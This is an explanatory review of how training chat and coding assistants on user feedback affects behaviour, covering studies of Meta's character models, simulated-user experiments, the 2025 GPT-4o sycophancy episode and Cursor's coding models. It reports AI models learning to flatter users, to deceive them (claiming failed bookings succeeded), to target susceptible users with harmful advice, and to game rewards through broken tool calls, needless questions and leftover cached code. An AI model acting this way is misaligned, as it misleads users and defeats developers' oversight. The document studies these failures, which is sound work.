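- Uneven ratios: the balance of positive and negative reactions differs greatly between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for pictures. The reward model can predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply.
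- Earlier mood: if a user already sounded happy or annoyed, the reward model gives too much weight to that and too little to the latest reply.

The first two biases can directly change how an assistant behaves. When asked for a formula, for example, it might guess which column holds the fees instead of checking. The other two mostly make the score less informative. If a user has already started a romantic role-play, every possible reply gets the same bonus for being part of one, so the bonus doesn't help choose between them. The bonus could do harm if a reply can turn an ordinary conversation into a romantic one.

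These findings come from a small internal study, and Nie and colleagues don't report the size of each bias. The heart experiment supports the second bias, since hearts also clustered at the end of conversations and the model learned to say goodbye.

After version 12, Meta used the two behavioural scores only to help select training examples. The system generates several replies to a real user's message, ranks them, and keeps the best one if its score is high enough. The chat model then learns to imitate the replies that were kept. This pushes the model towards high scores less strongly than reinforcement learning does, because it imitates replies an existing model has already written instead of searching for whatever scores highest. The behavioural scores still influence what the model learns, and small influences can accumulate over many rounds. Meta has not published a comparison of training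 with and without the behavioural scores, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

Another of Meta's experiments shows that the reward doesn't cause every bad habit. The team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't affect the scores. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues think the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. So if an assistant becomes more effusive after training on user feedback, the users' reactions may be only part of the reason.

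### Users who reward bad answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users, because it would be unethical to train a chatbot to encourage real people's gambling just to see whether they approve. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Meta had trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely before the next round.

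They chose four situations in which they expected user feedback to reward bad behaviour.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to drink, steal or hurt someone | Supporting the wish | Encourage it, and sometimes advise on how to carry it out |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim that the booking succeeded, or discourage the trip |
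| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks so that more users try it |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At the start, the model behaved well in almost all of these situations, except for some of its advice on harmful actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

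A model can be expected to learn to encourage drinking if every user rewards it for doing so. In the therapy setting, the researchers therefore made only a few users susceptible and the rest sensible. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The majority's preference for careful advice doesn't protect the minority if a model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose 98 users in 100 press thumbs-up for careful advice, and the other two press it only for encouragement. A model that gives everyone the same kind of answer does best with careful advice, which gets 98 thumbs-up. A model that can identify the other two users and encourage them gets all 100. The developer would see satisfaction rise by two points and might well release the new version. On social networks, feedback from a few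 people can improve everyone else's feed, but a model that tailors its answers can respond to the minority without regard to what most users want.

The model used a short profile to tell users apart, similar to what an assistant with a memory might store. At first, the profiles of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or easily led. Williams and colleagues found that the model still targeted these users without such hints, as long as something else distinguished the groups. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way because the model normally has no information about who will judge its reply.

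### How well the fixes worked

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the developer would have had more reason to think the model was safe. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original, because the test questions didn't contain the cues that set off its harmful replies.

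Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini review conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a longer set of written principles, or a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. In another version, they kept the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best across the four situations.

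In the booking task, the veto led the model to deceive users in a different way. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising this kind of reply as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini recognised and removed most harmful replies, but the trained model still became harmful by learning from the borderline conversations that remained.

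Reading the model's reasoning was not a safeguard either. The researchers gave one trained model a private space to think before answering. Thinking rarely stopped it from giving a harmful reply, and it usually justified the reply as being for the user's good. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a reviewer who took it at face value would have seen a model that seemed to care about its users.

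In a related experiment, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to compete for an audience's approval with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The training in *Moloch's Bargain* used whichever of two texts most of 20 simulated people preferred. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons they highlight, but the absolute rates were often low and the results differed between models. Their most striking figure, 188.6% more disinformation in social media posts, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's posts. The other model's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training. In sales, one version's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while it won almost no additional customers, so misrepresentation and sales didn't always rise together. In the one check with real people, participants chose the trained model's sales pitch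 in 520 of 925 comparisons, which confirms that the training made it more appealing.

### Lower quality, more use or a change of tone

| Study | Quality | Engagement or retention | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Somewhat lower helpfulness score, slightly more safety violations | Not reported for the live test | Not measured |
| Irvine and colleagues | Fewer rewrites, otherwise not measured | Higher | Not measured |
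| Nie and colleagues | Better at following character instructions, mixed on general tests | Higher in most versions | Not measured |
| Williams and colleagues | Much worse | Not measured | Simulated users took harmful actions more often |
| El and Zou | More false claims in most comparisons | Slightly higher, almost entirely with simulated audiences | Not measured |

The heart experiment is the best evidence of lower quality after training on real users' reactions. The changes were mostly in tone, which some users presumably liked, but the helpfulness score fell further when the weight on hearts was larger. Nobody tested whether the answers became less accurate. Because the reward model couldn't detect accuracy, only the helpfulness score could have favoured accurate answers during training.

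The results for Meta's characters are more favourable. In tests where people mildly provoked the characters, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But version 7 solved only 50.5% of a set of difficult maths problems, compared with 68.0% for the standard Llama model, and it was also worse at programming. Later versions recovered part of the loss in maths, so more training for engagement didn't steadily reduce ability. The team was also fixing refusals, repetition and language errors throughout, and users may have stayed longer because of those fixes.

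None of the studies with real users measured reliance. Longer conversations and more return visits show that people used the product more, which on a companion app may be a form of attachment, but they don't show misplaced trust. Of the five studies, only the simulated advice task recorded what users did with the advice, and the researchers had made the harmful choice in that task pleasant.

### Social chat and task help

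Whether users keep chatting is a more reasonable measure of quality for a companion than for a spreadsheet assistant, because people use a companion for the conversation itself, while a spreadsheet session may end because the formula works. The bias against clarifying questions also matters more for tasks. A character that guesses what a user meant can be amusing, but an assistant that guesses which column to add up can get the total wrong.

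Continued use is therefore a better training signal for Meta's and Chai's character products than for other assistants, so results from these products may make it look safer than it would be elsewhere. But developers of task assistants can check formulas and facts and include the results in the reward, an advantage that character products mostly lack.

General assistants combine both uses in one model. In the heart experiment, the rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues trained for hearts, helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts, yet the helpfulness score still fell. People who send hearts during role-play can therefore influence how the same model answers the treasurer, who may never have sent one.

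### What simulated users can show

Experiments with simulated users show that if people reward deception, an ordinary training method can quickly teach a model to deceive, even if the model has had safety training. The model can also learn to deceive only the people who reward it. These experiments don't measure how many real people give such ratings. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made their simulated users susceptible, and they admit that the advice task is unrealistic.

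The booking result depends least on these choices. Users who can't see that the tool failed can be pleased with a false confirmation even if they aren't gullible, and most people who hand a task to an assistant can't see such failures. The experiment in which people caught fewer of a model's errors after the model was trained used real evaluators, which makes the simulated result more believable for tasks whose outcome is hard to check.

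Real products may not reach such extremes. Meta combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety and penalised large departures from the original model, and its model learned to say cheerful goodbyes rather than to lie. But Han and colleagues looked at average scores and read samples of replies, and both methods could miss behaviour aimed at one user in 50. Harmful patterns may also be much rarer than that, since Anthropic's study found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. At that rate, a signal as sparse as Meta's hearts would provide very few examples to learn from. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that targeting weakened as the susceptible group shrank, but the smallest group they reported was 2% of users.

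They also trained the model on conversations of up to ten steps to see whether it would learn to influence users more gradually. The training was too unstable to answer that question, and harm didn't increase compared with conversations of one or two steps. An assistant might also make someone dependent over hundreds of conversations, each of them helpful. Meta tested its characters for a week at a time and Chai followed its users for a month, but neither checked what people could still do without the chatbot.

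## What did the GPT-4o update of April 2025 show?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users in an A/B test liked it. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment, so outsiders know about the update from the company's statements and from journalists, who relied heavily on unnamed employees.

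### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller statement on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that it usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes to memory, the age of the data and the use of user feedback, including an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

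OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the primary reward favours a balanced reply over a flattering one by 1 point, and user approval favours the flattering reply by 2 points. If user approval has weight *w* and the primary reward has the rest, then:

Lead of the balanced reply = (1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w

With *w* at 0.2, the balanced reply leads by 0.4. Suppose two training changes each raise *w* by 0.1. Staff who tested either change alone would find the balanced reply still ahead by 0.1. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.2.

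OpenAI said in its first statement that it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models how to behave, so what was new may have been the separate reward or its weight. The company has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

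OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. By then many users had complained publicly and shared ChatGPT's more absurd replies, which let outsiders scrutinize some conversations that would normally have stayed private.

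### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. It reports that engineers built many candidates for the April update and chose the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety for the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

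The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. One member said the team had found that it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be literally true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but didn't record it as a test result. Both indicate that some staff had doubts and that the company gave more weight to users' reactions.

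The evidence on return rates is more mixed, because OpenAI has confirmed that it considers user behaviour, but only unnamed employees claim that HH brought people back more often. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI had begun tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, which some colleagues found controversial. OpenAI also says that its A/B tests look at ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that daily and weekly return rates had become "an important measuring stick" by April 2025, but they don't attribute this to anyone. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* calls these rates the decisive metrics, which is a stronger claim than the Times report it cites makes.

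### A reward and a release criterion

OpenAI used the thumbs ratings as a reward during training, so they could change what the model wrote. It used the return rate, along with other results, to compare finished versions. Only the return rate is implicit feedback, and OpenAI has explained its role less well than that of the ratings, which are explicit feedback.

The reward can explain how the model learned to flatter users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams that examined HH after its withdrawal concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI said more cautiously that the feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. Neither account includes a test in which OpenAI retrained the model without the extra reward to see whether the flattery disappeared.

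Choosing between candidate models by return rate can't make any of them more flattering, but it can favour the most flattering one. Suppose there are five candidates whose return rates have a correlation of 0.5 with flattery. The best of five random draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the candidate with the highest return rate would be about 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. That is a modest increase, but if a company repeated the choice over five updates, each starting from the last winner and with the same spread of candidates, the total would be about 2.9 standard deviations. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, though nobody outside the company knows how it chose each one.

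A preference for HH's replies would have been a reason to choose HH even without the higher return rate, so it isn't clear that the return rate changed the decision. The return rate could also have risen for a reason unrelated to flattery, such as the engineers' work on ChatGPT's memory.

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This makes sense if users enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later. But if HH did bring people back the next day, then measuring next-day return would have rewarded flattery, as thumbs-up ratings did. OpenAI hasn't published how long its A/B test ran, so the test may have ended before anyone tired of HH.

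### Was GPT-4o sycophantic already?

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made ChatGPT too "sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

People had evidently liked the late-March model too. It took second place on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which ranks models by users' comparisons of their replies (Willison, 2025). OpenAI had been training on similar comparisons by its own users, according to a Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; reposted by Low, 2025). ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

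People who worked on early versions of GPT-4o told the Journal that training heavily on these choices had done little to improve its results on internal tests of science and reasoning. The model still did far better than expected on LM Arena. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. If these accounts are right, the April reward added to an approach that OpenAI had been using for about a year.

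A rival explanation is that sycophancy comes mostly from earlier stages of training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and only then on people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three open models: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Its three tests count how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, agrees with the user's stated opinion, and protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows the average scores across the three models, where higher scores mean more sycophancy.

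| Test | After text prediction | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with stated opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later increase in agreement with stated opinions was in OLMo 3, from 82% to 94%, during a stage after preference training that rewards answers a computer can check. Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophancy, and found that the four datasets that activated it most in each model all consisted of example answers. They treat this as suggestive evidence, not as proof, that those datasets caused the behaviour.

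These results make it less likely that ratings alone made an honest assistant sycophantic. They also help explain why going back to GG didn't solve the problem. But HH was noticeably more sycophantic than GG, and a shared starting point can't explain a difference between two successive versions of the same model. The fresher data in the April update might explain part of the increase if it included new example answers.

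The open models are also an imperfect comparison because they have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their developers didn't train them on the reactions of hundreds of millions of users. The tests measure how often replies are sycophantic, so they wouldn't detect a change from mild praise to telling someone he is a genius. If a model already agrees with users more than 90% of the time, its score can't rise much.

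### The protests and the retirement

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o. Users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. According to OpenAI (2026), these users said that they needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people, while The Decoder wrote that it could be hundreds of thousands. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so if one user in twelve was paying, about 1.2% of those who could choose it did so. OpenAI said business and education customers could keep using it in customised assistants until April 3.

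OpenAI cited low use as a reason for retiring the model. According to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision. A researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from the campaign to keep the model. One user, Brandon Estrella, said the model had talked him out of suicide.

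The protests show that some people relied on GPT-4o and that a few depended on it emotionally. They don't show how much of this attachment came from flattery, or whether people would have been better off without the model. They also show that user signals can count against a safeguard. According to Fortune, some users disliked GPT-5.2, the model OpenAI offered instead, partly because its guardrails discouraged the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. A company that judged the guardrails by those users' satisfaction or return visits would have concluded that they had failed.

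### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy directly, by scoring replies for it and using the score as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these results, where lower is better:

| Model | Score on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Most recent GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, slower reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users with the fast version of GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. OpenAI used the latest GPT-4o as the baseline rather than HH, so it didn't exaggerate the improvement by choosing the worst version. However, it doesn't say whether the system that scored replies in training also scored these tests. If it did, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the flattery that system detects while still flattering users in subtler ways.

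Within days, users' complaints had begun to push OpenAI in the opposite direction. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, adding remarks such as "Good question". In an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the company said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It later credited feedback from GPT-4o's supporters with shaping the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Many of the complaints about teasers in March 2026 concerned GPT-5.3 Instant. In that model's release notes, OpenAI said that changes to tone, relevance and conversational flow directly reflected user feedback. None of this shows that feedback caused the teasers, but user preferences continued to influence how ChatGPT talked.

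Outside tests mostly examined how the models handle mental health crises, which is a narrower question, since a model could improve at this and still praise a bad business plan. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory also found clear improvement, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%.

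Other companies' assistants can be sycophantic too. Willison quotes figures Anthropic published in 2026, according to which Claude behaved sycophantically in 38% of conversations where people sought personal guidance about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

### "Better use of user signals"

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had "changed how we use feedback", and told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that feedback signals wouldn't become too powerful. It still used feedback to train GPT-5's router, which decides whether the fast or the slower model answers a question. OpenAI trained the router continuously on measured correctness, users' preferences and when users switched models. Switching models is a form of implicit feedback.

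Commercial pressure grew that autumn. In October, Turley told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

In December, Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman had sent staff a "code red" memo asking for improvements to ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". As an example, the memo said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirms the memo through its own sources, but says that Altman didn't specify which fixes to prioritise. The evidence for the phrase about user signals is therefore the Journal's direct quotation from the memo. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* repeats that quotation without independently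 confirming it.

It is less clear what Altman wanted staff to do. The Journal connects the phrase with one-click feedback and choices between two replies, and reports that he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on them. One person who had worked on GPT-4o said the approach had produced a "wow" increase in daily users. OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The memo shows that Altman still considered user signals a good way to improve ChatGPT, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI went back to the training method it used for the April update.

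### What one episode can establish about reliance

HH did well with users in the A/B test, but OpenAI then judged it unfit to keep. This one case is enough to show that an assistant isn't necessarily better because users prefer it. It can't show how often users prefer a worse version. Outsiders heard about HH because it failed conspicuously, and they may never hear about updates that users preferred and that were real improvements.

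The claim that HH was "worse" also needs qualifying, because HH scored well for intelligence and the vocal users who mocked it may not have been typical. But it failed OpenAI's written standard for its models, which discourages sycophancy. OpenAI says HH validated doubts and urged impulsive actions, and an assistant that does this serves people badly whether or not they enjoy it. The experiments in which flattering advice made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise support that judgement, although they didn't test HH.

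There is much less evidence about reliance itself. Neither OpenAI's statements nor the Times investigation includes a measure of whether people accepted more wrong answers from HH or acted on more of its advice. Greater reliance could explain more frequent returns, but so could better memory or curiosity. HH was the default for only about four days, too short a time for a lasting loss of skill or independence. It also can't account for most of the nearly 50 mental health crises that the Times found among ChatGPT users, because the reporting covers a much longer period. OpenAI and others dispute how far chatbots cause such crises.

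To find out whether the return rate rewarded reliance, OpenAI would have had to compare two versions that differed only in how much they flattered users, then check what users did when each gave a wrong answer. Its engineers could probably have built them, since they had already made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes.

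## What happens when a coding assistant is trained on what users keep?

ChatGPT's records usually end when a user copies an answer into something else, so they couldn't have shown what most people did with HH's advice. A coding assistant works inside the program where people write and run their code, so its developer can see whether a user accepts an edit, whether the code runs, and whether the edit is still there an hour later. Behavioural signals should therefore be most likely to reward quality here. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described training two models on such signals. All the results are the company's own, and it published them without the underlying data.

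### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit as she types, and she accepts it by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the reward with three values:

| What happens | Reward |
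|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | +0.75 |
| The user rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| The model shows no suggestion | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the user accepts, then:

Expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A company that preferred a threshold of 40% could use rewards of 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

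Cursor could have added a separate filter, as GitHub Copilot did in 2022, but it chose to retrain Tab itself with a policy gradient method. The model's choices vary randomly, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely:

Direction of the update = average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the choice)

The gradient is the change to the model's weights that would most quickly make that choice more likely. The formula works only with choices made by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025 each round took one and a half to two hours.

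The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted almost as many suggestions as before, or slightly more. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new model would show 79 and users would still accept about 25, but they would reject 54 instead of 75. Programmers were interrupted less often, which is an improvement, but the figures don't show that the code they accepted was any better.

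Accepted code gets the same reward whether it is correct or wrong. Under the simplified values, the average reward for showing a wrong suggestion is positive unless users catch more than three-quarters of them. The programming students in Wen and colleagues' experiment caught at most 70%. Errors should be easier to spot in Tab's suggestions, which are shorter than the programs those students judged, but the students had ten minutes for each program.

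### A new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that carries out a request by reading files, running commands and editing code. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding environments. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward there for code that is correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice. But it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a further stage that learns from real users:

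1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. Cursor adjusts the model's weights according to the rewards.
3. It runs the updated model on its own tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the reward can reflect a user quickly undoing the edit, but not a bug she discovers the following month.

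Cursor hasn't published the full reward, but it has explained how it judges changes to the software around its models. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's proposed changes that are still in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read users' replies. It takes a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job, and a user pasting in an error report as a sign that it didn't.

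Jackson and colleagues report three results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

They don't say how many people took part, how long an edit had to last, or how much of the change could be due to chance. If the percentages are relative and 80% of edits persisted before, about 82% persisted afterwards. The shorter wait may have caused some of the fall in complaints. If the reward included persistence and follow-ups, successful training should improve both, whether or not the code got better.

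### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples could never receive a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

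Suppose a success scores 1 point, a failure scores −1, and *s* is the chance of success. An honest attempt then scores 2*s* − 1 on average, while a broken call scores 0 because the example is discarded. A broken call therefore scores better on any task the model would fail more than half the time. With a 20% chance of success, for example, an honest attempt averages −0.6. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, it is never better than an honest attempt.

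Tab also gets zero reward when it makes no suggestion, but Cursor chose that value on purpose. A programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing, whereas one who asked an agent to fix a bug still has the bug if the agent sends a broken command.

Composer's other trick was to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. It learned to do this because part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse option, however many questions Composer had already asked. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring that rate and changed the reward to stabilise it, though it hasn't published the new formula. At Meta, by contrast,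 a reward based on thumbs-up discouraged useful questions.

This second trick could have looked like progress if Cursor had measured only the share of edits that persisted. Suppose Composer edits code in response to 100 requests and 80 of the edits persist. It then starts asking questions instead of editing on the 20 riskiest requests, where only 8 edits would have persisted. Now 72 of 80 edits persist, so the rate rises from 80% to 90% even though users keep eight fewer edits. Cursor was tracking how often Composer made edits, but the published results for Composer 1.5 don't include that figure.

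Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while people who need to finish their work will object. The argument is persuasive for the two tricks Cursor found, since both left the work visibly undone, but less so for faulty code that looks finished, because the user has no reason to complain.

Automatic tests help with some of those faults, but a model can also exploit the tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. The tests rewarded the result even though the model had avoided part of the problem.

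### How long code lasts and how often it needs fixing

Measuring whether programmers keep a suggestion corrects one fault in the acceptance rate, which also rewards suggestions they accept only to see formatted and then delete. Suggestions that stay in the code are harder to judge.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) compared code from AI agents with code from people after both were merged into open-source projects. People and agents later changed or removed agents' lines at 1.11 times the rate for human lines, a difference that chance could explain (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But they corrected agents' lines at a 49% higher rate, mostly to fix bugs. A developer who looked only at how long the code lasted would have seen little difference.

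The higher rate of corrections is less certain than it looks. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reran the designs of five published studies on their own data and found that this result depended on how researchers identified bug fixes. In their data, simple keyword rules agreed with human judgements much less often than language models did.

Measured persistence depends on similar decisions, such as whether a line still counts as the same line after someone renames a variable. Rahman and colleagues tried 88 combinations of such choices. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. Code from Devin, an agent that works autonomously, was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects when the researchers treated every line as independent, but in only three when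 they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together. A company that rewards persistence has to make these choices too, and its reward may change with them.

How long code lasts also depends on the file it is in. An earlier analysis of the same projects, *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that a file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether agent code would be modified than the code's own text. An edit to a file that nobody opens again will persist whether it is good or bad. If the treasurer's spreadsheet recorded persistence, her formula could score well for a year even though it left out March.

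Maintainability, or how easy code is to understand and change later, creates a similar problem. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) looked for technical debt (flaws that make future work harder) in 302,600 AI-written commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 projects, and checked whether the flaws remained in the latest version. It concluded that AI coding assistants create hidden maintenance work. Any flaw that remained would have counted in the assistant's favour under a persistence reward.

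### More code, fewer comments and few extra releases

Evidence from companies can show whether accepting more code leads to trouble later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The company counted merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review, and merging adds it to the main code.

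| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly, despite the extra code and thinner human review. Developers also weren't more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Both measures should have got worse if the new code had been full of serious faults, so these results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability.

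Other research on maintainability is mixed. He and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, which found faster development in the short term and more complex code in the long term. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more difficulty building on code written with AI help than on other code.

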